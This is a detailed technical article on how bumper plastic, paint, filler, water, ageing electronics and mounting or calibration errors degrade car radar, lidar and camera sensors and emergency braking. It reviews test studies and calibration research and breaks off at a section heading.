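Most car radars sit behind a bumper or badge, and the plastic in front of them acts as an optical component. At 77 GHz, the wavelength is 3.9 mm in air but only 2.4 mm in bumper plastic, which has a refractive index of about 1.6. Many bumpers are about 2.4 mm thick, so small changes in thickness matter.

Each surface of the plastic reflects about 5% of the power. In a sheet 2.4 mm thick, the wave reflected from the far side travels two wavelengths further than the one from the near side. One of the two reflections is also inverted, so they cancel and almost all the power passes through. In a sheet 3.0 mm thick, the difference is two and a half wavelengths, so the reflections reinforce each other and the sheet reflects 19% of the power. By the √T rule, the extra 0.6 mm of plastic reduces the radar's range by 10%, even if the plastic absorbs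 nothing.

No single thickness is perfect for all directions. For a wave arriving at 60 degrees to the perpendicular, the 2.4 mm sheet behaves as if it were 2.0 mm thick, so the reflections no longer cancel. Designers choose a thickness that works acceptably over the radar's whole field of view and frequency band. A replacement bumper that looks identical from outside but has a different thickness can upset this compromise.

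#### Paint

Paint is much thinner than the bumper, but metallic paint contains aluminium flakes that can raise its refractive index far above that of plastic. If the coloured layer is 0.02 mm thick with an index of 4.5, and the manufacturer has adjusted the plastic's thickness to suit this paint (about 2.2 mm), the painted bumper reflects only about 1% of the radar power.

If a body shop sprays a second identical layer over the first, the reflection rises to about 9%, and a third layer raises it to about 25%. The radar's range falls by 4% after the first respray and 13% after the second. The two new layers together are thinner than a human hair. The effect grows faster than the amount of paint because the original design cancelled the reflection from only one layer.

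These figures come from a calculation for a flat sheet that absorbs no signal, and real paints vary widely. A paint shop that matches a silver colour by eye may use more or larger flakes than the car factory did. A thickness gauge would not detect this difference, because it measures thickness, not refractive index.

#### Filler and angle errors

Repairs can also make a radar misjudge direction. A radar finds direction by comparing the phase of an echo (its position within the wave cycle) at several receiving antennas. An echo from an object on the left reaches the left antenna slightly earlier. For two antennas half a wavelength apart, the phase difference in degrees is 180 × sin θ, where θ is the angle to the object. One degree of direction corresponds to only about 3 degrees of phase.

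Filler, the paste that body shops use to smooth dents, slows the radar wave. With a refractive index of 2, one millimetre of filler delays it by about a quarter of a cycle. An even layer delays the wave equally at all antennas, so the measured direction stays correct. But filler is rarely even, and if its thickness increases by 1 mm across a 50 mm wide area in front of the radar, it bends the wave by about 1.1 degrees, like a prism. A car 100 metres ahead then appears 2 metres to the side of its true position, more than half a lane width.

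Reflection also causes angle errors. Part of an incoming echo bounces off the front of the radar, hits the inside of the bumper and returns to the antennas with a delay. If the radar's front reflects 4% of the power and the three-layer bumper reflects 25%, the delayed wave has a tenth of the direct wave's amplitude and can shift its phase by up to 5.7 degrees. In the two-antenna radar, a shift at one antenna moves the measured direction by up to 1.8 degrees. With the original paint, the limit would be about 0.4 degrees.

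Realignment can correct a constant error, such as one caused by an even wedge of filler. The error caused by bouncing waves changes with the direction of the object, so a single angle correction cannot remove it. Radars with many antennas are less sensitive to this error because part of it averages out.

### Water and dust in front of a radar

Water strongly absorbs and reflects radio waves at 77 GHz. A continuous film 0.1 mm thick is calculated to let through about 20% of the power in each direction, absorbing almost half and reflecting the remaining third. Since the signal has to cross the film twice, it returns with only about 4% of the power it would have without the film, and the radar's range shrinks by 55%. Even a 0.01 mm film reduces the range by about 11%.

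Dry dust has little effect on radar. Its grains are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, so a layer 0.1 mm thick behaves like a thin sheet of light plastic and reflects less than 1% of the signal. The same layer would nearly blind a lidar. A smooth film of water severely weakens the radar signal but hardly affects most lidars. A vehicle that carries both sensors therefore has some protection against either kind of contamination, but wet mud can disable both.

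The shape of the water matters for radar, as it does for cameras. A water-repellent bumper might gather the 0.1 mm film into beads 1 mm thick that cover only a tenth of the surface. If the beads block the wave completely, 90% of its amplitude still gets through the gaps, which is about 81% of the power (0.9²), compared with only 20% for the continuous film. When polish or a factory coating wears off and water starts to spread out, the same shower can reduce the radar's range much more than it did when the car was new.

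Ice and snow weaken the signal much less than liquid water does, because ice absorbs little at these frequencies. A thick layer still reflects part of the wave, as any sheet of the wrong thickness does. Once the ice or snow begins to melt, the liquid water absorbs the signal strongly. A radar can therefore work during a cold drive and fail when the bumper warms up in a car park or tunnel.

Measurements on real covers are harder to find than such calculations. Possenti and colleagues say there is comparatively little research on radar faults, and cite studies in which water and dust on the cover weakened the signal. In the Virginia Tech tests, Stowe and colleagues found that road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced sensor range and the number of points. Measurements from ordinary repaired bumpers, listed by paint, filler and thickness, would show how often the worst cases in these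 calculations occur.

### Ageing radar electronics

Car radars usually have no moving parts, which removes one major cause of wear. Possenti and colleagues name two kinds of electronic degradation: a gradual loss of amplification in the receiver and the failure of single antenna elements. Both come from a study by Ridder and Narayanan, who modelled an airborne radar, so neither fault comes with a measured rate for cars.

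A loss of amplification in a radar receiver may have little effect on its range. The first amplifier boosts the echo and the noise that arrives with it by the same factor, so their ratio barely changes if the factor falls. Only the noise from later parts of the circuit becomes relatively stronger. If the first amplifier contributes 2 units of noise and the later parts contribute 9 units divided by the amplification, a drop in amplification from 100 to 50 raises the total from 2.09 to 2.18 units and reduces the radar's range by about 1%.

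A weaker transmitter has a larger effect, although the fourth-root rule limits this too. A 20% loss of power reduces the range by 5%, and a 10% drop in range requires a loss of more than a third of the transmitted power. Slow ageing of the transmitter is therefore less of a concern than a bad paint job.

A failed antenna element, by contrast, affects how the radar measures direction. If one of four receiving antennas fails, the radar keeps 93% of its range because the other three still collect enough signal. But it has fewer points along the wave from which to determine angles, and the gap left by the failed antenna makes some directions harder to tell apart. The radar may report a car in the wrong lane, or a second car that does not exist.

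Heat probably contributes to both slow and sudden changes. Possenti and colleagues cite studies on cooling problems in car radars, deformation of their chip packages and calibration drift with temperature. If the circuits behind two antennas warm up differently, or a solder joint changes after years of heating and cooling, the phase difference between the antennas shifts. For the two-antenna radar, an uncorrected phase shift of 6 degrees changes the measured direction of every object by about 2 degrees without weakening the echoes.

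## Misalignment and calibration drift

Even a radar, lidar or camera that works perfectly reports wrong directions once its mounting has moved. Extrinsic calibration describes the mounting with six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Yaw turns the sensor left or right, pitch tilts it up or down, and roll rotates it about its viewing direction. A sensor mounted 2 cm too far to the left places every object 2 cm to the side, whatever the distance. An angle error displaces distant objects more than near ones, so a small angle error usually does more harm than a small shift.

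An intrinsic error lies inside the sensor. When heat lengthens a camera's focal length, points move outwards from the centre of the image, whereas turning the camera moves the whole image in one direction. Intrinsic errors are not always easy to distinguish from a change in the camera's orientation. With a 6 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels, sliding the lens sideways by 0.1 mm moves the image by 33 pixels, and turning the camera by one degree moves it by 35. Software that corrects the stored orientation would remove most of the error in both cases, even though the camera did not turn in the first.

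### How a mounting moves

A minor collision can turn a sensor suddenly, and so can a windscreen replacement, because the fitter has to take the camera out and clip it back in. These events give someone a reason to check the calibration, but slow drift does not. Its causes, according to Stowe and colleagues, include sagging bumpers and suspension, loosening brackets and years of vibration. If a camera bracket has two fixing points 5 cm apart and one creeps by only 0.17 mm, the camera turns by 0.2 degrees.

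Luggage, soft tyres and worn springs can tilt the whole car, leaving its sensors aligned with the car but not with the road. On a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase, soft rear tyres that lower the back by 1 cm make every sensor point 0.2 degrees higher. Luggage or worn springs that lower the back by 3 cm tilt the car by 0.6 degrees.

Some movement also lasts only a fraction of a second. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) describes two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car. Their relative yaw, pitch and roll varied significantly from frame to frame on a highway. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a relative yaw of 0.05 degrees would make such a pair measure 150 metres as 168 or 135 metres, depending on the direction of the yaw.

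### From an angle to a wrong position

A yaw error ψ moves an object at distance R sideways by

R × tan ψ

A one-degree misalignment shifts the measured position of an object 100 metres away by about 1.75 metres, which is half the width of a 3.5-metre lane. On a motorway, according to *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026), the software may then place the car ahead in the next lane and not react to it, or place a car from the next lane in the vehicle's own lane and brake for no reason.

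A pitch error matters most to a single camera that infers distance from the point where an object touches the road. If the camera is at height h and sees this point at an angle φ below the horizon, the distance on a flat road is

d = h / tan φ

For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the point where a car 50 metres away touches the road is 1.49 degrees below the horizon. If the camera has sagged by 0.2 degrees and the software doesn't correct for it, the car appears higher in the picture, and the software computes an angle of 1.29 degrees and a distance of 58 metres. If the camera points 0.2 degrees too high, the computed distance is 44 metres.

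| True distance | Camera 0.2° too high | Camera 0.2° too low |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 19 m | 21 m |
| 50 m | 44 m | 58 m |
| 100 m | 79 m | 137 m |

The error is roughly d² × δ/h, where δ is the pitch error in radians, so it quadruples when the distance doubles. A downward error is more dangerous because it makes obstacles seem further away. At 1.5 degrees, the formula no longer works for the car at 50 metres because its tyres appear to be on the horizon.

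Roll has a similar but weaker effect towards the edges of the picture. For a car 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, one degree of roll changes φ by about 0.1 degrees and the computed distance by 3 to 4 metres. For a car on the right, the error has the opposite sign.

Turning a lidar or radar can make it place objects at the wrong height, even though the distance it measures does not change. A lidar that has tilted down by one degree makes the road 50 metres ahead appear 0.87 metres higher than it is, and software that separates the road from obstacles by height could mistake one for the other.

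### The same camera on another car

Stowe and colleagues tested a misaligned camera on the track at Virginia Tech. They moved the camera, which outputs the positions of detected objects, from one sedan to another of similar size. The second car's windscreen had a different slope, which tilted the camera by a few degrees, and the camera also sat a few centimetres higher or lower. A driver steered each car in a slalom at 15 mph (24 km/h) past a stationary car, while differential GPS recorded the true positions.

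On the first car, the reported position became more accurate as the target came closer. On the second, it was off by a few metres both lengthwise and sideways throughout the run, with the largest offset at long distance. The camera reported the target as closer than it was, which would fit a camera pointing higher than the software assumed.

The errors are smaller than the simple formula predicts. With a pitch error of two degrees, a camera that relied only on φ would estimate a distance of 50 metres as 21. Either the runs were at short range or the camera's software also used other cues, such as the apparent width of the target. The test had only one pass per condition, and the driver swung wider in the second, so the size of the error is less certain than its pattern.

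### A Nissan Altima in four states

*The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) is a white paper from Ascential Technologies on whole-car tests at the Transportation Research Center in the United States. Ascential's Burke Porter brand, which sells calibration equipment, commissioned the tests. The testers drove one 2024 Nissan Altima with a forward camera and radar. They first tested it as found, after 12,900 miles without a collision or repair. They also tested it with disturbed sensors and no recalibration, after a poor calibration, and after a calibration that followed Nissan's instructions.

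| State of the car | Lane alert distance, right side | Closest distance to target car | Closest distance to pedestrian dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 20 cm | 12.2 m, no collisions | 0.5 m, some collisions |
| Disturbed, not recalibrated | No alerts | No braking, collision every time | No avoidance |
| Poor calibration | 9 cm | 12.5 m, no collisions | 1.5 m, no collisions |
| Good calibration | 19 cm | 14.3 m, no collisions | 1.3 m, no collisions |

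The clearest result came from the car with the disturbed camera. With the camera a few degrees out of alignment, the car neither warned nor braked, even for a target as large as another car. According to Autobody News, a technician can cause this error by clamping this model's camera into its bracket incorrectly, and Ascential's Brunno Moretti claims that this happens all the time.

The evidence on calibration quality is much weaker. The poorly calibrated car avoided every collision and on average stopped further from the pedestrian than the well-calibrated one, whose average of 14.3 metres excludes one run in bad weather. The poorly calibrated car's lane alerts came late on the right, which Ascential attributes to a yaw error. The results also give a closest distance of 4.2 metres to the target car in the state where the Altima hit it every time, so that figure cannot be the smallest gap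 between the two cars.

The most surprising claim, reported by Autobody News, is that the car as found hit a target in four of seven tests. It avoided the target car every time, so all four hits must have been on the pedestrian dummy. Moretti suspects that the brackets had drifted within a year's driving. The testers had an arm that measures sensor alignment to the millimetre, but the white paper gives no angles for the car as found, so the drift remains a guess. If the car also had seven pedestrian runs and no hits when well calibrated, all four hits would fall in the same state by chance about 7% of the time. Moretti points out that this was one study of one vehicle. The insurance claims for older Subarus and Hondas mentioned earlier do not suggest that most cars lose their emergency braking after a year.

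### Calibration in the workshop

To recalibrate a camera, a technician places a board with a known pattern at a specified spot in front of the car. Software compares where the pattern appears in the picture with where it should appear, and uses the difference to update the camera's stored orientation. For a radar, the technician uses a metal reflector instead of the board. Some cars instead need to be driven on a well-marked road.

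With this method, any error in the board's position becomes an error in the stored orientation. A board 4 metres from the camera and 5 cm off the car's centre line adds a yaw error of 0.7 degrees, which is a sideways error of 1.25 metres at a distance of 100 metres. To calibrate the Altima poorly, the testers copied practices they had heard of in the trade, such as working outdoors on uneven ground with the target off-centre. One dealer had told them that he used his garage door as the radar reflector.

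The car must also be set up as it will be driven. I-CAR, a training organisation for American collision repairers, quotes the 2024 Altima's service manual, which requires correct tyre pressures, a full fuel tank and a four-wheel alignment before radar alignment. Wheel alignment matters because a car whose rear wheels point slightly to one side travels at a small angle to its centre line. A radar aligned with the bodywork would then point to one side of the direction of travel.

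Stowe and colleagues interviewed manufacturers and suppliers and found no standard procedure that independent workshops could apply. They also warn that a car may store no fault code when a sensor is out of calibration. Ascential cites a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which about two thirds of owners whose windscreen had been replaced reported problems with their assistance systems afterwards. The survey covers every kind of problem, including warning lights, so it does not measure how many cameras were misaligned.

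### When camera and lidar no longer line up

Many perception models combine a camera with a lidar or other cameras. To do so, the software uses the stored extrinsic calibration to project a position in space into each image, then collects the image features there. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a one-degree rotation error in the calibration shifts the projected point by 35 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away is only 20 pixels wide in the image, so the model collects features from the background beside them.

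Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, measured how calibration errors affect BEVFormer, a camera-only detector. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, and its detection score, NDS, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, size and orientation. When they disturbed the stored calibration of five cameras, BEVFormer scored 28.0%. With an added module that moves the sampling points, it scored 39.7%. They both trained and tested the module on simulated disturbances, so it may do less well with kinds of drift not covered in training.

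Detectors that combine cameras with lidar tolerate camera misalignment much better than camera-only detectors. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a camera–lidar detector kept 96.7% of its clean score when the cameras were half a degree off, and 98.1% with a module that learns to align the two kinds of data. At two degrees, the module raised the score by 6.5 NDS points. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) likewise found only minor losses with distorted camera extrinsics.

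Tests that disturb only the camera's calibration do not reveal the limit of this tolerance. Tahiraj and colleagues compared four detectors with the lidar turned by +3 degrees and then with the camera turned by −3 degrees. Both changes produced the same mismatch between the sensors, but the detectors' scores fell sharply when the lidar was turned and hardly at all when the camera was. The detectors take an object's position mainly from the lidar, and at 50 metres a three-degree lidar error moves that position by 2.6 metres.

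Adding a camera can make results worse than using lidar alone. In *Geometry-Aware Fisheye-LiDAR Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection in Low-Overlap Setups* (2026), the fusion model BEVFusion scored 0.573 on real recordings with imperfect calibration, while a lidar-only detector scored 0.742. The scores are a version of NDS that excludes speed errors. The paper attributes the gap to calibration because BEVFusion's estimates of which way objects faced were close to random. But BEVFusion also had the largest orientation errors on simulated data, so its design probably explains part of the gap.

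### How a car calibrates itself on the road

A workshop visit corrects the calibration once, but software can also estimate it continuously while the car drives. One industry expert told Stowe and colleagues that sensors already do this to compensate for small changes due to ageing.

One method estimates the camera's orientation from vanishing points. On a straight, flat road, parallel lane markings meet in the image at a point that corresponds to the direction of the road. When the camera yaws by one degree, this point moves sideways by 35 pixels, and a change in pitch moves it up or down. The tilt of the horizon gives the roll. *SensorX2car* (2023) describes software that uses this method and outputs a value only when 100 consecutive estimates have a standard deviation within 0.005 radians (0.29 degrees). Averaging them then reduces the random error well below that.

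Other methods use the car's own motion (ego-motion). When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight backwards in the data from a correctly aligned lidar. If the lidar has a yaw error of one degree, they also seem to move sideways, by 17 cm for every 10 metres driven. Tahiraj and colleagues trained a network to recognise this sideways motion, using errors between 0.5 and 5 degrees. They removed moving objects with the dataset's hand-drawn bounding boxes, which a car on the road does not have.

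Doppler measurements can reveal that a radar is misaligned. A car driving at 20 metres per second approaches a post 45 degrees to one side at 20 × cos 45° = 14.1 metres per second. If the radar is turned by one degree, it reports the post at 44 or 46 degrees, and the speed expected for that direction differs from the measured speed by about 0.25 metres per second.

Another approach matches the output of different sensors. Where the lidar's distances jump, for example at the side of a parked van, the camera image usually has an edge too. The software turns and shifts the lidar points until as many jumps as possible fall on edges.

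*SceneCalib* (2023) compared an automatic method with garage calibration on 25 recordings from one vehicle over two months, and the automatic method did as well or better. However, it used recordings of 25 to 65 minutes, while a car needs a correct calibration in the first minute of a trip. *RC-AutoCalib* (2025) reports that a network corrected random calibration errors between a radar and a camera image by image, and that a detector then lost only 0.27% of its mAP compared with the true calibration. If all the cars in a dataset carry their sensors in nearly the same places, a network can partly memorize those positions, which would not help on a different car.

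### Poor scenes

*Click-Calib* (2025) notes that some feature-based calibration methods work only in particular situations, such as on straight roads with clearly painted lane markings. Methods that use image edges can run anywhere, but trees, shadows and road texture produce many edges that are unrelated to distance.

Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, show that automatic correction can make calibration errors worse. They added errors to the camera–lidar calibration in 27 recordings from Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, and let an edge-matching program correct them from single frames. The correction increased the average error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees. The program also moved away from the true calibration when they had added no error. When they examined the small errors more closely, they found that in 93% of cases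 the program had chosen a wrong orientation that matched the edges better than its starting point did.

Using 20 frames together reduced large rotation errors by 2.5 degrees but increased the position error by 18 cm. The program's confidence score did little to separate good corrections from bad ones. With a single frame, its AUROC was 0.51 for small errors and 0.65 for large ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Pooling both groups gave 0.75, but only because the score could tell large errors from small ones.

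Learned methods can do better than this simple, untrained program, but they are still far from the accuracy that the pitch example requires. The network in *CalibSwitch* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) finds the calibration without a starting value, and its average error on nuScenes was 5.9 degrees and 25 cm. Its estimates also fluctuate with light, occlusion and the number of lidar points, so a second network decides when to accept a new one. Under lasting changes, the second network accepted about one in ten estimates, and a fusion detector scored 1.43 mAP points higher than when the software adopted every estimate. Being selective matters even more for a car that starts with a good factory calibration, because a bad correction replaces a value that was nearly right.

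### Errors that driving does not reveal

When a car drives straight ahead, the scene in its camera seems to flow outward from a point in the direction of travel. The position of that point in the image fixes the camera's yaw and pitch, but not its roll, because rolling the camera about the direction of travel leaves the point where it was. Song, Richard and Olivares-Mendez (2025), in *Observability Investigation for Rotational Calibration of (Global-pose aided) VIO*, prove a related result for a camera paired with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Motion in a straight line without turning can leave at least one of the three angles between the two sensors undetermined. More data of the same kind does not help, and they warn that blindly calibrating such an angle can give unpredictable results.

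Steering errors can also make calibration ambiguous. *Observability Analysis of Joint Steering and Extrinsic Calibration* (2026) examines a vehicle that estimates its lidar's position and yaw together with a constant steering error. Standing still, driving straight and driving in a steady curve can each leave some combinations of these errors indistinguishable, so the vehicle needs a mixture of movements. Motorway driving may not provide that mixture for half an hour.

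### Two sensors that are wrong together

Comparing sensors with each other cannot reveal an error they share. If a camera and a lidar sit on the same roof bracket and it turns by one degree, their data still line up, but both place a car 100 metres ahead 1.75 metres too far to one side. Both sensors also shift together when a loaded boot tilts the whole car. These errors can be detected only by comparing the data with something else, such as the road or the direction of travel.

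Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, give the algebra for one lidar and two cameras. Let T₁ and T₂ be the transformations from the lidar's coordinates to those of each camera. If both estimates contain the same error E, it drops out of the relation between the cameras:

(T₁E)(T₂E)⁻¹ = T₁T₂⁻¹

A check that goes from one camera to the lidar and on to the other therefore looks perfect whatever E is. Such an error can come from the lidar itself. In their measurements on six precisely machined frames, the estimated position of the lidar differed from the true one by 7.6 mm on average, mostly because the calibration had absorbed small errors in the vertical angles of the lidar's beams into the extrinsic values. Correcting these angles reduced the difference to 3.0 mm, but the results of the usual consistency checks barely changed. A few millimetres do not matter on the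 road, but an intrinsic error that grows with age could go undetected in the same way.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one has moved. Tahiraj and colleagues point out that many programs are trained always to correct the lidar. If the camera has moved, such a program may rotate correct lidar points to match the misaligned camera image. This replaces an error that barely affects detectors' scores with one that lowers them sharply.

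A third sensor can help identify which sensor has moved, because the other two still agree. This check fails if two of the three share a mounting, since they can move together. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) calibrates all three sensors together and tests the method with simulated camera errors of up to 5 degrees and half a metre, much larger than those from a sagging bracket.

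### A correction that hides a loose bracket

Even correct self-calibration can hide a mechanical fault. If a screw works loose and a camera sags by 0.1 degrees a month, the software corrects for the sag, so the distance estimates stay accurate and the driver gets no warning. After a year the camera points 1.2 degrees too low and no longer captures part of the upper scene, which recalibration cannot restore. The next pothole may then move the camera further or faster than the software can correct.

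A loose camera also shakes. If it swings by 0.2 degrees either way, its average angle over several minutes can be correct while single frames place a car 50 metres away anywhere from 44 to 58 metres. Slow self-calibration cannot remove this error, and calibrating every frame brings back the noisy estimates that Zhang and colleagues had to filter out.

The software's corrections to a camera's calibration can indicate why the camera has moved. A steady trend points to creep, a sudden step to a knock, and growing scatter to a loose screw. A manufacturer could store the corrections and send the car to a workshop once their total passes a limit set well below the largest correction the software can make. If the software just overwrites each old value, a mechanic who later inspects the car sees a well-calibrated camera and has no reason to check the bracket.

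## From a degraded signal to a failed safety function

An industry expert told Stowe and colleagues that a sensor with 75% of its view blocked may still reach half its normal range. Whether the car then loses a safety function depends on how much range that function needs. A radar whose range falls from 200 to 100 metres can still detect obstacles far enough away for a car to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h).

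The Virginia Tech study that NHTSA published in December 2025 makes it possible to test whether a defect twice as bad makes the function twice as unreliable, because it followed the same artificial defects through three stages. It screened them on stationary sensors, then drove sensors past a car at a known position, and finally tried the defects on three production cars.

### Defects made to a recipe

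The researchers first looked for damaged parts in repair shops and scrapyards but found too little variety, so they made their own defects on small plastic panels that they could put in front of any sensor. The first stage used only extreme defects, with a traffic cone, a speed sign, a car and a person as targets 20 to 60 metres away.

For each sensor, the study used a few measurements, such as the mean intensity of a lidar's returns. It calculated how far each defect moved these from their clean values in either direction, scaled the results from 0 to 1 and averaged them. A high score therefore means a large change, but not necessarily a harmful one. The scores were also noisy. Entries with no treatment averaged 28% across the radars, about half the score of the highest-scoring treatment (57%) and about the same as duct tape or leaves.

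The later stages used five treatments for optical sensors and five for radars, each at low, medium and high severity. The optical panels were sandblasted, tinted, or coated with clear silicone sealant (to imitate tree sap), shellac varnish, or a film of fumes from heated plastic. The radar panels carried clear epoxy, steel-filled epoxy, driveway asphalt patch, spruce needles, or car body filler over an aluminium mesh.

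Severity mostly meant the amount of material applied, such as 3, 6 or 12 coats of shellac. For sandblasting, it meant 1, 5 or 10 passes. The levels were not based on signal loss, so "medium" asphalt and "medium" epoxy do not degrade the signal equally. Even with a single material, adding more need not degrade the signal further, as the effect of bumper thickness on radar shows.

In one comparison without an artificial defect, a new aftermarket bumper, 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker than the carmaker's own, lowered a radar's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel, equivalent to losing a fifth of the signal power or about 6% of the range. Stowe and colleagues suspect that the bumper's thickness or moisture in the plastic caused the loss.

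After this stage they dropped the person as a target because clothing without reflectors returned so little lidar light. This simplified the later tests but removed the case in which a weakened signal matters soonest. All the results below are for cars. Including pedestrians would have been feasible, since *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, another study on Virginia's test roads, used dummies of vulnerable road users as well as a vehicle in a collision-warning and braking scenario.

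### Driving past a car at a known position

For the second stage, the researchers mounted two cameras, four lidars and four radars on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. One radar had separate near and far scans, so the radars produced five data streams. The target was a second Impala, and satellite receivers on both cars gave their positions to about 10 cm. In some runs the first car closed in on the moving target and fell back again, and in others it slalomed towards the parked target.

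To count lidar or radar returns from the target car, the software drew a box 1.8 times the car's size around its known position and ignored everything outside. A perception system on the road does not know that position in advance. Ignoring returns outside the box also hides large position errors. The track was nearly empty as well, so these tests show how much signal was left, but not whether a perception system would have found the car in traffic.

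#### Lidar

The largest loss came from placing a heavily sandblasted panel in front of a 128-beam lidar. At 13 metres, the number of returns from the target fell from 2,050 to 62, and their mean intensity from 24.1 to 4.9. Sixty-two points are probably enough to detect a car at that distance. But the number of beams that hit a car falls with the square of the distance. At 50 metres, the clean lidar would get about 140 returns and the obstructed one about four. These estimates are optimistic because echoes from farther away are also weaker. The panel could therefore be harmless in a car park but prevent the lidar from detecting distant cars on a main road.

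Sealant in front of a solid-state lidar gave a less orderly result, also at 13 metres:

| Sealant | Returns from the car | Mean intensity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 29.6 |
| Low | 428 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 454 | 24.9 |
| High | 303 | 27.2 |

The medium panel returned more points than the low one, and the high panel returned brighter points than the medium one. Sealant looks clear, but its uneven surface and curved edges act as weak lenses. They send some beams away from the car and may concentrate others on it, so the result depends on the layer's shape as well as its thickness. Stowe and colleagues suggest this lensing could sometimes increase the returned signal.

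The difference of 26 points between low and medium sealant may also be meaningless. In another comparison with the same lidar at the same distance, the clean count was 666 instead of 495, and the researchers do not explain why. High sealant lowered the count by 36% in that comparison and 39% in this one, so the loss at the high level is much better established than the order of the low and medium levels.

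The lightest tint left only 172 of the 495 returns, fewer than the thickest sealant did. A person looking through the two panels would be unlikely to guess this, because lidars use infrared light.

#### Camera

The researchers evaluated only one of the two cameras, the one that outputs object positions instead of pictures. Most treatments did not change its maximum detection distance for the target, and the researchers do not report a loss from sandblasting. Sandblasting thus had little effect on the camera's range, although it removed 97% of the lidar's returns. The lidar needs a narrow beam to stay intact through two passes of the panel, while the camera can still detect a car when contrast is reduced. Sandblasting would have impaired the camera much more under a low sun, a condition the tests did not single out.

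Shellac stopped the camera from detecting the car in nine trials, at all three severities in three of the four driving patterns. Three coats were enough to prevent detection in these patterns, so adding up to nine more made no difference. This failure was hard to predict from the static scores, because shellac had scored 9%, one of the lowest values, on the only carmaker's camera in the first stage. Sealant at low severity noticeably shortened the detection range in the fast slalom, but the thicker layers did not.

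#### Radar

A radar expresses the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would return the same power. The usual unit is the dBsm, defined as

dBsm = 10 × log₁₀(area in square metres)

so every 10 dBsm is a factor of ten. In the fast slalom, the short-range 24 GHz radar gave these averages, which Stowe and colleagues read from a chart:

| Panel | Average | Area | Compared with clean |
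|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 dBsm | 0.25 m² | – |
| Filler and mesh, medium | −18 dBsm | 0.016 m² | One sixteenth |
| Spruce needles, low | +8 dBsm | 6.3 m² | 25 times |

The percentages in the text, a decrease of 82% and an increase of 172%, do not follow from these values. The correct figures are a decrease of 94% and an increase of about 2,400%. The text also gives a decrease of 109% for another radar, which is impossible because an area cannot shrink by more than 100%.

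If the filler and mesh weakened every echo by a factor of 16, the radar's range would halve. But needles cannot amplify an echo 25 times. More likely, the average covers only the echoes that the radar still detects. Suppose a clean radar receives ten echoes from a car, one of 6 m² from its flat rear and nine of 0.1 m² from smaller parts. The average is 0.69 m². A layer of dirt then removes three quarters of each echo's power. The strong echo now appears as 1.5 m² and the weak ones as 0.025 m², too faint to detect. Only the strong echo is left in the average, which more than doubles to 1.5 m² even though every echo is weaker.

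Losing weak echoes can help the software. In the fast approach runs, the same 24 GHz radar detected the target more often behind the high level of filler and mesh than behind the low and medium ones. In the fast slalom, its position errors also shrank at the higher levels. Stowe and colleagues suggest that only the strongest echoes got through and that most of these came from the car. Alternatively, the high panel may not have been the worst one. They describe the three levels in two ways, and in one description all three panels have the same mesh and differ only in how much filler covers it.

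The mesh had holes 3 to 4 mm wide. Radio waves hardly pass through metal holes much smaller than their wavelength, which is 12.5 mm at 24 GHz but 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. The mesh therefore affected the 24 GHz radars more in the static tests.

Some clean-sensor results were too poor to serve as a baseline. The long-range 24 GHz radar never tracked the parked car in the fast slalom, even without a panel. In the slow slalom, both 24 GHz radars detected it only within 40 metres, although they are specified for more than 75 metres.

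### Emergency braking on three cars

The third stage used three unnamed production cars that each combined data from a forward camera and a radar. A panel covered each car's radar but left the camera clear as the car approached a stationary soft dummy car at 25 mph. The collision warning and the automatic braking either both worked or both failed.

Vehicles 2 and 3 passed in all 15 conditions with a degraded radar, while Vehicle 1 failed in 6 of 14. The table lists Vehicle 1's results next to the radar results from the second stage.

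| Panel | Radar streams (of five) with significantly fewer returns within 45 m | Vehicle 1, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler and mesh | 4 | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Steel-filled epoxy | 2 | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Clear epoxy | 2 | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Spruce needles | 1 | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Asphalt patch | 0 | Worked | Failed | Failed |

Whenever Vehicle 1 failed at one level of a material, it also failed at every higher level tested. Six failures scattered at random over the 14 tests would produce this pattern only about 4% of the time. Adding more material took the car from working to not working in a single step, which came at a different level for each material.

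Asphalt patch did not significantly reduce the returns of any radar in the second stage, yet it disabled the braking at two of three levels. Clear epoxy reduced the returns of two radars but never affected the braking. Ranking the materials by lost returns would therefore have understated the risk from asphalt patch and overstated the risk from epoxy. Part of the mismatch may arise because many second-stage runs used only the low severity. Vehicle 1 may also carry a different radar from those on the roof of the Impala.

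#### Lost range is an unlikely cause

A car travelling at 25 mph needs about 13 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². To cut a radar's range from its normal 200 metres to that distance, the panel would have to weaken the echo by a factor of about 50,000. A few millimetres of asphalt patch seems unlikely to do that, given that it had so little effect on the other radars.

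The radar therefore probably still received the echo, but the software did not act on it. Stowe and colleagues note that the panels changed the strength of echoes more than their position, and that Vehicle 1's software may rely on an accurate radar cross-section. If, for example, the software needs a reading of at least 1 m² to treat a stationary object as a car rather than a drain cover, a panel that lowers the reading from 1.2 to 0.9 m² would prevent the car from braking. Alternatively, the software may have detected that the radar was blocked and switched the function off. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers observed only whether the car warned and braked.

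#### Two ways to combine a camera and a radar

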